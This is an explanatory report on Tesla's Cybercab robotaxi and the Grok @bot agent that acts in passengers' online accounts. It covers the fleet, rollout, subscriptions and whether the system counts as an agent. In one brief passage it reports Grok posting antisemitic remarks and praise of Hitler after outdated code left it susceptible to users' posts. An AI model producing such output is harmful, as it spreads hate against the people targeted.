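# The Grok agent in Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi

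## The Cybercab, Grok and Grok Bot

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla builds as a driverless taxi. In October 2026, Tesla gave passengers in its Cybercabs and Model Y taxis access to Grok @bot, an AI agent that can act in a passenger's online accounts. An agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps in outside software, choosing at least some of them itself.

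Grok is an AI model and chatbot from SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until July 2026. Tesla uses it as the voice assistant in its cars. Grok Bot is a separate SpaceXAI product whose agents ("bots") work on a computer in the cloud. Grok @bot refers to Grok Bot when a person in a Tesla uses it by speaking to Grok. Tesla's own Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which is separate from Grok, drives the car.

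### The car

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a cabin with two seats, a touchscreen and no steering wheel, pedals or glove box. The doors swing out and up, and the trunk holds two checked suitcases and two carry-ons. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*, written for first responders, adds that the car is gold, with large wheel covers and no side mirrors. The car relies on cameras to see the road. Rival robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, a laser-based sensor, as The Texas Tribune noted on the day of the launch.

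Passengers order a ride in Tesla's Robotaxi app, get in, buckle up and touch "Start Ride" on the screen. They can ask the car to pull over, but they have no way to drive it.

Engineers call this Level 4 automation, on a scale maintained by the standards body SAE International. A Level 4 car drives without human help, but only within set conditions such as a mapped area. In Austin, Texas, that area measured about 288 square miles at the end of August 2026, and a driverless trip had to stay inside it for the whole route, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab fleet grows in Austin ahead of launch event* (2026). The article also reports that, under a state law that took effect in late May 2026, the operator, in this case Tesla, certifies itself by attesting that its vehicles are capable of Level 4 driving, insuring them and keeping an up-to-date list of them with the state. Levin's *Tesla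 Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla determined that the Cybercab is street-legal.

The name FSD also covers more than one thing. According to Tesla's rider guide, FSD is the technology behind the whole Robotaxi service. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the Cybercab the first car built specifically for "unsupervised" full self-driving, meaning that nobody in the car has to watch the road. Tesla also offers FSD to owners of its ordinary cars. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune described that version as partial self-driving software and reported that US regulators had opened several investigations into its safety.

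### Launch, fleet and private sales

Tesla showed a prototype of the Cybercab in October 2024 and began production in 2026. Its taxi service, which it calls Robotaxi with a capital R, had started in Austin in June 2025 with Tesla cars that still had a wheel and pedals, and at first with safety drivers aboard. The Cybercab joined the service on 3 September 2026, and paid rides began the same day, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026) explained that the app picks a Cybercab or a Model Y for each ride based on which cars are free and how many people are travelling.

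The fleet started small and grew quickly. On the evening before the launch, Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, Xinhua reported. By 11 October Tesla was announcing that more than 300 Cybercabs served Austin, according to EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026), so the fleet was roughly that size when the agent arrived. Tesla added 200 Cybercabs to the Texas register on 17 November, bringing its total to 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys, according to 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). With that batch Tesla overtook Waymo, which had 1,321 driverless cars registered in the state. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) gives the latest figure, 1,107 Cybercabs after Tesla added a record 285 on 26 November.

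These figures count registered cars, and as 凤凰网 noted, the register does not show where a vehicle will operate or whether it has begun to carry passengers. Hale found that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107. Riders' logs miss cars that nobody reports, so the number of Cybercabs in service in late November was probably between the two figures. Some of the gap may be cars waiting to enter service. Malik (2026), in *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet*, cites Tesla as saying that it builds Cybercabs faster than it puts them into service.

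For more than two months, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin. Dallas became the second city on 19 November. That day, Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* listed the rest of the network, which has only Model Ys: Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando, Miami and the San Francisco Bay Area. In the Bay Area, California's rules require a supervising driver in the car.

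Private buyers do not have the car yet. Tesla opened orders by invitation on 13 November, at $29,990 plus a $299 monthly subscription, with a non-refundable $1,000 deposit, according to Klender's *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (2026). Malik adds that Tesla will deliver only to its five Texas markets for now, and that owners can use the car only where Robotaxi already runs. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month. Levin reported that Musk also said Tesla had not finished the software an individual needs to keep the car from getting stuck with no way to rescue it, but that he expected it in "a week or two". Tesla staff currently free stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

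Even when sales begin, they will change little for some time. In October, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy told investors that every Cybercab off the production line was going into the company's own fleet, and Musk said Tesla would keep the large majority, according to Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. A person who talks to Grok in a Cybercab is therefore almost always in a car that Tesla owns and a stranger will use next.

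### Grok in Tesla cars

Grok reached Tesla's cars in July 2025 as a chatbot that could not control the vehicle. Tesla put it into all new cars delivered from 12 July, and into older ones with a suitable processor, recent software and an internet connection. Drivers could pick a voice and a personality, from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged", and ask it questions. George (2025) noted in *Tesla's Grok AI Has Landed. Here's What We Know* that Grok could not set a destination or turn up the heating. Tesla's existing voice commands still handled those tasks. Days before the launch, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X, the social network that xAI owned. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had left Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones.

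An older Tesla support page, *Grok*, still states that Grok "does not issue commands to your Tesla vehicle". That was accurate in the summer of 2025 but stopped being true that December.

An update that began to reach cars on 8 December 2025 let Grok add and edit navigation destinations, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *2025.44.25.1 Release Notes*. One of Tesla's examples was a request for a Supercharger, its fast-charging station, within walking distance of a coffee shop. This requires a small amount of planning, because Grok has to find a place that meets both conditions and pass it to the navigation system. Tesla kept the function in beta, and the driver first had to switch Grok's personality to "Assistant", as Electrek (2025) reported.

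In April 2026 Tesla announced a wake phrase, "Hey Grok", which starts the assistant by voice. Until then drivers had opened Grok from the touchscreen or by holding down a button on the steering wheel, which the Cybercab doesn't have. The same update added location-based reminders. Tesla North's *Tesla Unveils 2026 Spring Update with 'Hey Grok' and More* (2026) gives the example of a driver who asks to be reminded to buy milk when the car is near home and gets the alert on arriving in the neighbourhood.

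Grok gained control of some cabin functions in the summer. Electrek's *Tesla's 2026 Summer Update* reports that it could place phone calls, search for and play music, adjust the climate, open the glovebox and answer questions about the car. Electrek judged that Tesla was catching up with most premium carmakers, whose cars already commonly had assistants built on language models, especially in China. In late August, Tesla enthusiast Sawyer Merritt gave Grok five orders at once. He said the car carried them out together, folding its mirrors, running the wipers at full speed, setting the temperature to 65 degrees, opening the self-driving app and opening the glovebox. Teslarati reported this and declared that Grok could now control basically anything in a Tesla. Tesla's release notes describe a narrower range of functions, including calls, music, climate and a search of the car's Controls panel.

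Some of this does not apply to the Cybercab, which has no side mirrors to fold or glovebox to open. Tesla's rider guide of 4 September mentions music, games and other media on the touchscreen but has no entry for Grok.

### Grok Bot and connectors

Up to the summer of 2026, Grok's commands in a Tesla reached the car's own equipment, the driver's paired phone and a music service. Outside the car, Grok could already do more through connectors, which are authorised links that let it read or act in outside accounts. According to xAI's documentation page *Connectors*, all Grok users can set them up, and the built-in ones include Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The user signs in once through OAuth, a standard way for one service to grant another limited access without sharing a password, and Grok can then use the account on demand, within the permissions granted. According to xAI's instructions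 for Google accounts, the calendar connector lets Grok search events and check when a person is free, and if the user has also granted write permission, Grok can create, change and delete events.

Grok Bot came out on 11 August 2026, in beta for desktop computers and iPhones. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) presents it as a team of "always-on agents" that a person messages like a colleague. The bots share a computer in the cloud, so a job continues after the user has put the phone away. They can also sign in to websites and applications and use them as a person would, even where there is no clean programming interface. SpaceXAI says they finish whole jobs and come back only when something needs the user's approval. In its own offices, it says, one bot updates customer records from call notes and another processes invoices that arrive by email. At launch, Grok Bot was available only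 to subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, the top tier of Grok subscription, and to two plans for Cursor, an AI tool for programmers.

### Why this agent is in this car

Other carmakers have chosen another company's assistant. Electrek called Tesla's choice of Grok unsurprising, and the reason is that Musk controls the companies behind both the car and the assistant. He runs Tesla, and he founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX, the rocket company he also controls, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Quartz. xAI is now SpaceX's AI division and was renamed SpaceXAI that July.

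Tesla also agreed on 16 January 2026 to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred shares, according to the company announcement quoted in Tesla Oracle's *SpaceX acquires xAI to build AI data centers in space*. When SpaceX took over xAI a few weeks later, that holding became an indirect stake in the combined company, as Electrek pointed out. Tesla therefore stands to gain, if only slightly, when more people use Grok, and its taxis introduce Grok to people who may never have opened the app.

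For now Tesla runs the taxi and SpaceX runs the agent that a passenger talks to inside it, but the two companies may merge. *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that Musk wanted a merger so that the companies could work more closely on chips, robotics and software. At the December meeting Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said that the two sides and their advisers were still working through the questions a deal would raise. Holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to support any deal, according to *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026).

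## What Tesla switched on in October 2026

Tesla released Grok Bot to owners of private Teslas in North America on 22 September 2026 and extended it to the Robotaxi fleet less than three weeks later. Some October coverage treated the Robotaxi release as a new product, which led to mistakes about who already had it.

### The September release in private cars

The first signs appeared on X in late August, starting with a user's question about managing agents from inside the car, according to *特斯拉车机系统有望接入Grok Bot，打造移动AI工作站* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. IT之家's *特斯拉北美车机上线Grok Bot，开车就能语音下单买咖啡、发邮件* (2026) reports that an engineer in SpaceX's AI division also disclosed the plan a few weeks before the release. *Groq Bot被引入特斯拉，这是Agent与车结合的样子*, a short item from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, mentions that some people had early access several weeks before the launch.

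Tesla announced the release on X on Tuesday 22 September. It told drivers they could check email, manage their schedules, shop online and have Grok Bot go through their existing conversations and to-do items, IT之家 reported. Drivers called up Grok as before, without opening a new app.

Two features arrived that day. Connectors, which link Grok to outside accounts such as Gmail, were open to every Grok user, while Grok Bot was limited to SuperGrok Heavy subscribers. *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox* (Bailey, 2026) describes connectors as the new feature and Grok Bot as a separate mode for errands that take several steps. Grok Bot itself needs a connector to reach some services, including email. A driver without the subscription could link a Gmail account and ask Grok about it, but could not give Grok Bot an errand with several steps.

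The early demonstrations involved real purchases. In one that IT之家 described, a driver using FSD in city traffic asked Grok to order his usual iced coffee from a nearby Starbucks. Grok set a route to the shop, confirmed the drink and the total, and placed the order. The coffee was waiting on the pickup counter when the car parked. IT之家 also reported that a shopping bot could look through the driver's Amazon cart and check out with saved payment details, and that a "chief of staff" bot could draft and send emails, create calendar entries and review documents.

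SuperGrok Heavy cost $300 a month, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.6 on Vertex AI and Grok Bot Free Trial*, a post on a vendor's blog. Kurfürst (2026), in *Do vozů Tesla přichází Grok Bot*, put the price of the full functions at about 6,400 Czech crowns a month, roughly the same amount. Jin (2026), in *Grok Bot появился в Tesla*, also reported that only SuperGrok Heavy subscribers could use the feature.

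Grok Bot was already available on more subscription plans outside the car than in it. SpaceXAI had widened access since the bot's launch in August, and by early September the cheaper SuperGrok Plus plan and several Cursor plans included it, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Can Now Build, Deploy, and Update Apps Autonomously*. A SuperGrok Plus subscriber could give a bot a job from a computer at home but not by voice from the driver's seat. Tesla said it would open the in-car version to other tiers in a later update, but IT之家 reported no date.

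### The profile fault

Putting the same agent into a taxi was a different problem. Around the time of the Cybercab's launch, Basenor's *Grok AI Is Coming to Tesla Robotaxi* pointed out that Tesla had designed Grok for owners talking to their own cars, whereas a robotaxi has no human driver and carries people who may never have owned a Tesla. An agent that works in personal accounts has to use the right person's accounts, and in a taxi that person changes with every ride.

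Tesla does have some idea of who is in the car, because ordering a ride requires signing in to the Robotaxi app with a Tesla account, which anyone can create. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi* support page, the service saves each rider's climate and media settings in a passenger profile for later rides. Riders who own a Tesla also get some of the settings from their own car. None of this gives the car access to a rider's Grok account, which is with SpaceXAI.

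On 9 October, an X user who posts as Dirty Tesla reported that he could not use his own profile in a Cybercab. Yun-Ta Tsai, an AI engineer at Tesla, promised a quick fix. *Tesla convierte sus robotaxis en oficinas y tiendas portátiles* (2026), an article in the Mexican newspaper Tribuna, gives this account and also reports that Tesla tested the fix for two days and then sent it to the whole fleet.

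By "profile," Dirty Tesla may have meant his passenger profile, which holds his temperature and music settings, or his Grok profile, which gives him access to his own connectors and bots. Without the Grok profile, Grok could do little for him beyond answering questions and controlling the cabin. The Grok profile fits better, because Tribuna describes the arrival of Grok @bot as the update that solved his problem. Tribuna also reports that Cybercabs had offered voice functions for the cabin since September. On that reading, the Cybercab already had a version of Grok, and the October update connected it to the passenger's own account.

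### The announcement

Tsai announced on X that Grok @bot was enabled in all Cybercabs and in the rest of the Model Y fleet, and he asked riders how it helped them and what needed improving. A few hours later, Tesla's Robotaxi account invited people to talk directly to their Grok @bot in a Robotaxi. This report relies on Tribuna's Spanish translation of both messages, so their exact English wording is uncertain.

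Tribuna dates Tsai's post to "Saturday 11 October", but 11 October 2026 was a Sunday. The weekday is probably the error, since the newspaper also puts the release two days after the complaint of 9 October. A time difference could also explain the mismatch, because a post sent late on Saturday evening in Texas is dated Sunday in Europe. Either way, the release happened on the weekend of 10 and 11 October.

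Tsai's statement covered more than the Cybercab. *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi* (Wilson, 2026) cited an NHTSA estimate that the whole Robotaxi fleet had about 1,000 vehicles at that time, which Tesla had not confirmed. Slightly more than 300 were Cybercabs. If the estimate is right, around 700 were Model Ys, so most of the cars that gained the agent that weekend had steering wheels.

The name also misled people. Tribuna called Grok @bot a variant of Tesla's assistant and asked whether it would reach private Teslas or stay in robotaxis, although private Teslas in North America had already had it for almost three weeks. The newspaper mentions the 22 September debut but presents it as the debut of Grok Bot itself, which was by then six weeks old. 华尔街见闻 used the name "Grok @Bot" for the private-car version in September, which is good evidence that the taxis received the same product.

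### What the agent has done in a robotaxi

The best-documented use of the agent in a robotaxi took place in Austin, during a ride by Sawyer Merritt, the Tesla enthusiast who had tested Grok's cabin controls in August. Tribuna reported that he asked the agent to add a cleaning product to his Amazon cart and that it did so during the trip. Musk then shared a public demonstration of the feature on X.

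Merritt's test shows that the agent could reach a passenger's own Amazon account from a Tesla taxi and change something in it, which Dirty Tesla's complaint had put in doubt. The stakes were low, because adding an item to a cart costs nothing and the passenger can remove it, whereas the coffee order in September involved a payment. One successful request by an experienced user is also very little evidence of how often the agent would pick the wrong product or fail to finish.

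Reports differ on what else it can do. Tribuna lists adding items to an Amazon cart, drafting emails, scheduling appointments and ordering coffee. Two days later, Wilson wrote that Tesla had not yet said which tasks Grok @bot enables, and suggested productivity tools, entertainment and links to smart-home devices as possibilities.

Wilson is right about the two October posts, since neither names a task, but he overlooked that Tesla had named several in September for private cars. Tribuna's list closely matches those earlier examples, so it probably describes the product in general rather than what people had done in a robotaxi. Of its four tasks, only the Amazon cart is tied to a named rider and a place. The others probably work in a robotaxi too, because the product is the same, but Wilson's inclusion of smart-home devices is a guess.

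Wilson also writes that Tsai described the system as a way to set the service apart from ordinary ride-hailing, and that Tesla presents Grok @bot as the main advantage of its driverless rides. Nothing like either claim appears in the two posts that Tribuna translated, and Wilson gives no direct quotes for them, so they may come from another post or from his own reading of Tesla's strategy.

He adds that Tesla had not addressed security concerns such as unauthorised voice commands and data privacy. The privacy claim is too strong, because Tribuna reports that the car automatically signs the passenger out when the ride ends. Neither article describes any protection against a command from the wrong person in the cabin.

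Both outlets also mentioned NHTSA investigations. Wilson described one into reports of robotaxis speeding in school zones, and Tribuna described an audit of the Cybercab's safety certification, with a deadline of 30 October. Neither outlet reported that NHTSA was examining Grok.

### Whether riders need a subscription

Tsai wrote that the agent was enabled in every car, but whether every passenger can use it depends on Grok Bot's terms. Tesla's two posts did not mention any terms.

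According to Tesla's support page in the spring of 2026, car owners needed neither a Grok account nor a subscription to use plain Grok, and could talk to it in a guest mode. Tesla reserved the right to change this. But a guest has no linked email or calendar for an agent to work in, so guest mode could not have supported Merritt's errand.

A rider probably needs a paid plan for the full agent. Grok Bot is a subscription product in which each bot belongs to a particular user, and the Robotaxi account invited people to talk to "your" Grok @bot. An automatic sign-out also implies that the passenger signed in. Someone whose plan does not include Grok Bot would presumably have no bot to call.

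However, Tribuna reports that the tasks in the robotaxi run through connectors, which all Grok users can set up. If the tasks require nothing else, a rider with an ordinary Grok account might be able to manage a calendar or draft an email without paying for Grok Bot. But the newspaper may have treated the two features as one, as other coverage did in September, and it doesn't report which plan Merritt had.

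Most likely, any rider with a Grok account can use connectors, while longer errands require a plan that includes Grok Bot. It is less clear whether that plan must be SuperGrok Heavy, as it was in private cars in September, or whether SuperGrok Plus is enough. The answer affects how many people the October release reached. If the September rule still applies, a passenger would need a $300 monthly subscription before getting into the taxi, and most riders would be unable to use the agent.

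Tesla charges private buyers of the Cybercab a monthly fee that is close to the price of SuperGrok Heavy but separate from it. The fee pays for what Tesla calls an Autonomy Subscription, Klender reported. People buy SuperGrok Heavy from SpaceXAI, whether or not they own a car.

### November and December

Tesla does not appear to have changed the terms for robotaxi riders by early December. Its Cybercab news in those weeks was about the growing fleet, the start of service in Dallas and private sales, which Musk expects to expand during 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The wider access that Tesla promised in September for other subscription tiers does not seem to have arrived either, though such a change could come in a routine software update and attract little coverage.

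Tesla has given no sign of excluding the agent from the cars it has added since Tsai's post, so the feature has probably spread as the fleet has grown, including to Dallas.

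## Whether Grok @bot is an agent or a voice assistant

In October 2026 the news site Teslarati described Grok @bot as an agent rather than a voice assistant. Other outlets used different terms. Wilson called it a digital assistant, though he included automating passengers' tasks among the capabilities Tesla claims for it. Kurfürst, writing about private cars in September, called Grok Bot an agentic layer on top of the Grok chatbot, one that does tasks as well as answering questions.

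Whether Grok @bot is called an agent or a voice assistant matters because the two need different permissions from the user. A voice assistant that sets the temperature needs access to the car's heating, while an agent that manages appointments needs access to a person's calendar and some freedom to decide what to do there. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) argued that this delegated authority was the important change for companies' IT teams. A passenger who links a personal account to the agent gives it the same kind of authority.

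### What makes a system an agent

The eWeek article contrasts agentic systems, which plan, use tools and take actions, with systems that only generate an answer. *Building Effective Agents* (2024), a guide for software developers by the AI company Anthropic, draws a finer distinction. It calls a system an agent if a language model directs its own process and decides which tools to use, and a workflow if programmers have fixed the sequence of steps in advance, even if a language model carries out some of them.

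An observer can check four things relevant to these definitions: whether Grok acts in outside systems, chooses its own steps, continues without new instructions and keeps a memory.

Acting in outside systems means changing something beyond the conversation and the car, such as a shopping cart or a calendar. This is the easiest feature to verify, because the user can check the account afterwards.

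An agent works out the steps to a result the user states, so it can adapt when something goes wrong. If a café has run out of the usual milk, an agent can look for a substitute or ask, while a system that follows a fixed sequence fails or orders the wrong thing.

A system continues without new instructions if it doesn't need a command for each step. It can stop for approval and still be an agent, and Anthropic's guide describes agents that pause for human feedback.

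An agent needs memory to keep track of what it has already done during a job. It may also remember preferences and earlier conversations from one job to the next, so the user does not have to explain them again.

Of the four, acting and choosing are essential. An email filter acts in an outside account and runs for years without instructions, but it is not an agent because it follows a rule its owner wrote. A chatbot that plans a holiday chooses steps, but it is not an agent either because it books nothing. Long-term memory is the least essential. A system could be an agent even if it forgot everything between jobs, and remembering its driver's position does not make a car seat an agent.

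### The argument for calling it an agent

The argument's first premise is that a system with all four features is an agent, which few people would dispute. Its second premise is the factual claim that Grok @bot has all four. The evidence is much better for some features than for others.

There is direct evidence that Grok @bot acts in outside systems. Merritt's request in Austin changed his Amazon cart, and the September demonstration in a private car ended with a paid order at Starbucks.

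The evidence that the bots choose their own steps comes mainly from SpaceXAI's description of the product. A user can message a bot with a task without first building a workflow. The bots also work on websites that have no programming interface, which software normally uses to exchange data with other software. On these sites, a bot has to navigate pages designed for people. Those pages change, and no programmer could have specified every click on every site in advance.

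Grok Bot makes fewer decisions in some uses. A user can ask a bot to watch a job once, save the steps as a routine and repeat them. A bot that replays a routine exactly is closer to what Anthropic calls a workflow. SpaceXAI says its bots also accept corrections to a routine and learn when to carry on and when to ask, so a saved routine probably still leaves them some decisions.

SpaceXAI is most explicit about its bots continuing without new instructions. It says they keep working in the cloud while the user is away. It also says they become more proactive over time, following up on conversations the user has dropped and starting work before anyone asks, which is more than the definition requires.

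A taxi ride may end before Grok @bot finishes an errand. Tribuna reported that the car signs the passenger out when the ride ends. Because the bot works in the cloud, signing out would not by itself stop the errand. One started on the way to the airport could probably continue during the flight.

The claim that Grok Bot has memory comes from SpaceXAI, which says bots remember conversations and learn how a person likes things done. eWeek pointed out in August that the company had published no documentation on how Grok Bot stores and deletes saved routines and long-term memory. In a shared car, any such memory would have to be tied to the passenger's account, not the vehicle. Tribuna reports that after sign-out the next passenger cannot see the previous one's conversations, which fits that design.

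The second premise also depends on whether the passenger has Grok Bot or only connectors, which Bailey treats as separate features. With connectors alone, Grok can act in an outside account, for example by adding a calendar event, but the passenger does more of the planning and asks for each action. A passenger with Grok Bot speaks to the same voice but can hand over the whole errand.

### Five requests from the back of a taxi

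Five requests that a passenger might make illustrate the difference between a voice assistant and an agent. The table lists what the software must do to fulfill each one, regardless of the product.

| Request | Acts outside the car | Leaves steps to the software | Continues without new instructions | Uses long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is that building?" | No | Few or none | No | No |
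| "Make it cooler" | No | Few or none | No | No |
| "Add this to my cart" | Yes | Some | Briefly | No |
| "Order my usual coffee for when I arrive" | Yes | Several | Until the order is placed | Yes, or an order history |
| "Clear my inbox and move tomorrow's meetings" | Yes | Many | Possibly for hours | Helpful |

To answer "What is that building?", Grok needs to know where the car is and may have to search the web, so it might use a tool and even choose its own search terms. But the answer changes only what the passenger knows. A single question like this doesn't blur the line between a voice assistant and an agent, though a long research task could, since it can involve dozens of searches that the software chooses for itself.

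The command "Make it cooler" changes conditions only in the cabin. The software has to convert "cooler" into a number of degrees, which is more interpretation than planning. Voice assistants in cars handled such requests before Grok did, as eWeek's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI Chatbot in Cars* noted in July 2025.

Carrying out more commands at once does not make a voice assistant an agent. In August 2026 Teslarati used Grok in a Model Y to set the cabin temperature and turn on the headlights, and praised Grok's ability to carry out many commands from one sentence. Merritt's demonstration that month contained five commands. In each case the person had chosen every action and Grok only had to recognise them. "Get the car ready for heavy rain" would be a harder test than a list of ten commands, because Grok would have to choose the actions.

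"Add this to my cart" is the borderline case. If the passenger names an exact product and a ready-made function puts it in the cart, the request is a voice command that reaches an outside account. If the passenger asks for "something to clean a leather seat", the software has to search, compare products and pick one. The cart looks the same either way, so Merritt's successful request does little to show whether Grok @bot is an agent or a voice assistant.

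The coffee order in the September demonstration was more complicated because Grok had to combine information from the car with an order in an outside service. It needed a memory or an order history to interpret "my usual," and the car's expected arrival time to interpret "for when I arrive." However, if a driver always buys the same drink from the same chain, a programmer could write a fixed sequence that does all of this.

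Writing one for "Clear my inbox and move tomorrow's meetings" would be far harder. "Clear" could mean archive, delete or answer, and the right choice differs from one message to the next. To move a meeting, the software has to find out who is attending and when they are free, propose a time and handle the replies. One colleague may refuse, which could affect the other meetings. Some replies may arrive long after the passenger has left the taxi.

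Grok's calendar connector can already perform each action needed to move a meeting. Kurfürst reported that Tesla was offering car owners something close to the second half of the request, a check that a new meeting did not clash with anything else. The full request needs an agent because it involves many decisions and waiting for other people. It is also the only one of the five requests that is clearly not an ordinary voice command.

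### What older assistants could do

Sceptics can point out that two of the five requests, including the one that Tesla's admirers like to show, had close equivalents almost a decade ago. Amazon's Alexa could add products to a customer's Amazon cart long before Grok existed, and in 2017 Starbucks released an Alexa function that reordered a customer's usual drink.

This is a good objection to the demonstrations, but it is weaker when applied to the product. Starbucks had to build its Alexa function, which worked only for Starbucks, and someone would have had to build another for an independent café. SpaceXAI says Grok Bot can use a café's website as a person would, without SpaceXAI or the café preparing anything. The result is the same for a coffee order, but Grok Bot can run a much wider range of errands, and no one has to foresee each of them.

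The objection does raise the standard for useful evidence, because a demonstration that Alexa could have matched in 2017 cannot show that Grok @bot is an agent. A better demonstration would be an errand that no company had built a function for, preferably with an obstacle partway through. For example, a passenger could ask the agent to find a florist that delivers to a particular hospital that afternoon, order something under $40 and choose another shop if the first has closed.

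In Tesla's cars, Grok caught up with the older assistants only in the summer of 2026, weeks before Tesla connected it to Grok Bot. Its name and voice stayed the same through both changes, so some journalists understandably kept calling it an assistant.

### Why the voice does not settle it

Passengers speak to Grok @bot as they would to a voice assistant. IT之家 reported that in private cars, Grok Bot runs inside the existing Grok interface.

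Speech is only a way of giving instructions. SpaceXAI's bots also take typed messages from a phone or computer, and a user can start a conversation on one and continue it on the other. If someone who types an errand to a bot at a desk is using an agent, so is someone who says the same words to the same bot in a taxi.

Grok @bot can be both an agent and a voice assistant, because "voice" describes how a person reaches the software and "agent" describes how it works. Wilson's term, "digital assistant," is accurate, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the assistant can work in a passenger's accounts, so Teslarati's term is more informative.

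Some of an agent's work is harder to supervise by voice. A passenger can scan a list of thirty emails in seconds but would need several minutes to hear it read aloud. If the agent then proposes to archive twenty-six of them, the passenger may be approving something they haven't taken in. This makes voice a poor fit for some jobs the agent can do, but it doesn't change whether the software is an agent.

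### Longer jobs

In the only well-documented use in a robotaxi, Grok @bot added a product to a cart, a short task that either an agent or a voice assistant could have done. SpaceXAI's examples of longer tasks come from its own offices.

In one example, an engineering bot reproduces a fault in a product by using the product's interface, files a report and passes the repair to a second bot that specialises in debugging. A sales bot updates customer records from call notes and drafts the follow-up messages. An operations bot assigns seats to new employees. Unlike the cart request, each job has steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. The engineering bot, for instance, has to reproduce a fault before it can describe it properly.

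SpaceXAI also says employees often put a "chief of staff" bot in charge of specialist bots for areas such as expenses, recruiting or the inbox. The bots message one another, share information about a project and refer "judgment calls" to a person. Drivers of private Teslas could also call on a chief-of-staff bot in September.

InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* similarly placed Grok Bot closer to general-purpose agent platforms than to tools designed mainly for software development, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It said Grok Bot overlaps somewhat with other agents that operate a computer, but combines persistent agents, memory of workflows and coordination between several agents in one consumer product. But InfoQ took its examples of longer jobs from SpaceXAI, so the article gives an outside opinion on what type of product Grok Bot is without independently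 testing it.

The company's evidence is limited to examples and testimonials from SpaceXAI employees in a launch announcement, with no figures for how often the bots succeed. One employee in sales says he showed a bot a workflow once and now trusts it to run "forever" without checking it. Another, in operations, says she checked on her bots every 15 minutes at first and later left them to work on their own. These accounts show that some people at SpaceXAI have stopped supervising their bots closely, but not that the bots no longer need supervision.

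Whether Grok @bot is an agent depends less on how often it succeeds than on whether it pursues goals and chooses steps. A system that does both but fails at half its tasks is still an agent, though a bad one. The longer jobs count as evidence because even a failed attempt at one would involve planning and acting in several applications.

The agent in a taxi can probably do everything that the one at a desk can when the passenger's plan includes Grok Bot, but this remains uncertain. The inference rests on its having the same name as the version in private cars, which had access to specialist bots. On that basis, Grok @bot is an agent, and it also acts as an ordinary voice assistant when a passenger asks for cooler air.

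### Waymo's ride assistant

Waymo, Tesla's main rival in driverless taxis, was working on a different kind of assistant a year earlier. TechCrunch reported in December 2025 that Waymo was testing the assistant, which was based on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher who is known for finding unreleased app features, had found its instructions in the code of Waymo's app. Waymo had not yet released it to the public.

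According to those instructions, the assistant could answer general questions and control the temperature, lighting and music. It could not change the route, adjust the seats or open the windows. If a passenger asked for something it did not support, it was to reply that it could not do that yet.

The version Wong found could thus have handled "What is that building?" and "Make it cooler". It could not have handled the other three requests, because the list of functions included nothing for a passenger's shopping, email or calendar. By the definition used for Grok @bot, it was a voice assistant, though with a more capable language model than the assistants of the 2010s had.

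The choice of model does not explain this difference. Developers can build agents with either Gemini or Grok, and in July 2025 Grok could do less in a Tesla than the Waymo assistant was meant to do in a taxi. The Tesla version became an agent because its developers chose to connect it to passengers' accounts and to a computer on which it could work. Waymo's instructions limited its assistant to tasks inside the cabin.

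## How a spoken request becomes a finished errand

When someone in the car speaks a request to Grok @bot, a bot working on a cloud computer carries it out by making a change in an outside account, such as adding a calendar event or paying for an order. SpaceXAI has documented the cloud part in detail, but no company appears to have publicly described the whole process.

The table gives the status of each link. "Documented" means a company involved has described it publicly. "Demonstrated" means a news report describes someone doing it in a Tesla. "Inferred" means it follows from other evidence.

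| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger wakes Grok | Documented | Tesla has described this for private cars; the method in a Cybercab is inferred |
| Grok handles the speech | Documented | Both private cars and robotaxis use Grok by voice |
| Grok hands the errand to a bot | Inferred | Errands get done, but no company has explained the hand-over |
| The bot works in the cloud | Documented | SpaceXAI describes this for Grok Bot in general, not for cars |
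| The bot reaches an outside service | Demonstrated | A coffee order in a private car and an Amazon cart in a robotaxi |
| The user approves an action | Documented | SpaceXAI describes this for its apps; approval by voice in a car is inferred |
| Grok speaks the result | Inferred | Grok talks to passengers, but reports do not describe how it announces a finished errand |

### From the cabin to the bot

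Cybercab passengers presumably start Grok by tapping its app on the touchscreen or saying "Hey Grok". IT之家 reported that both methods work in private Teslas.

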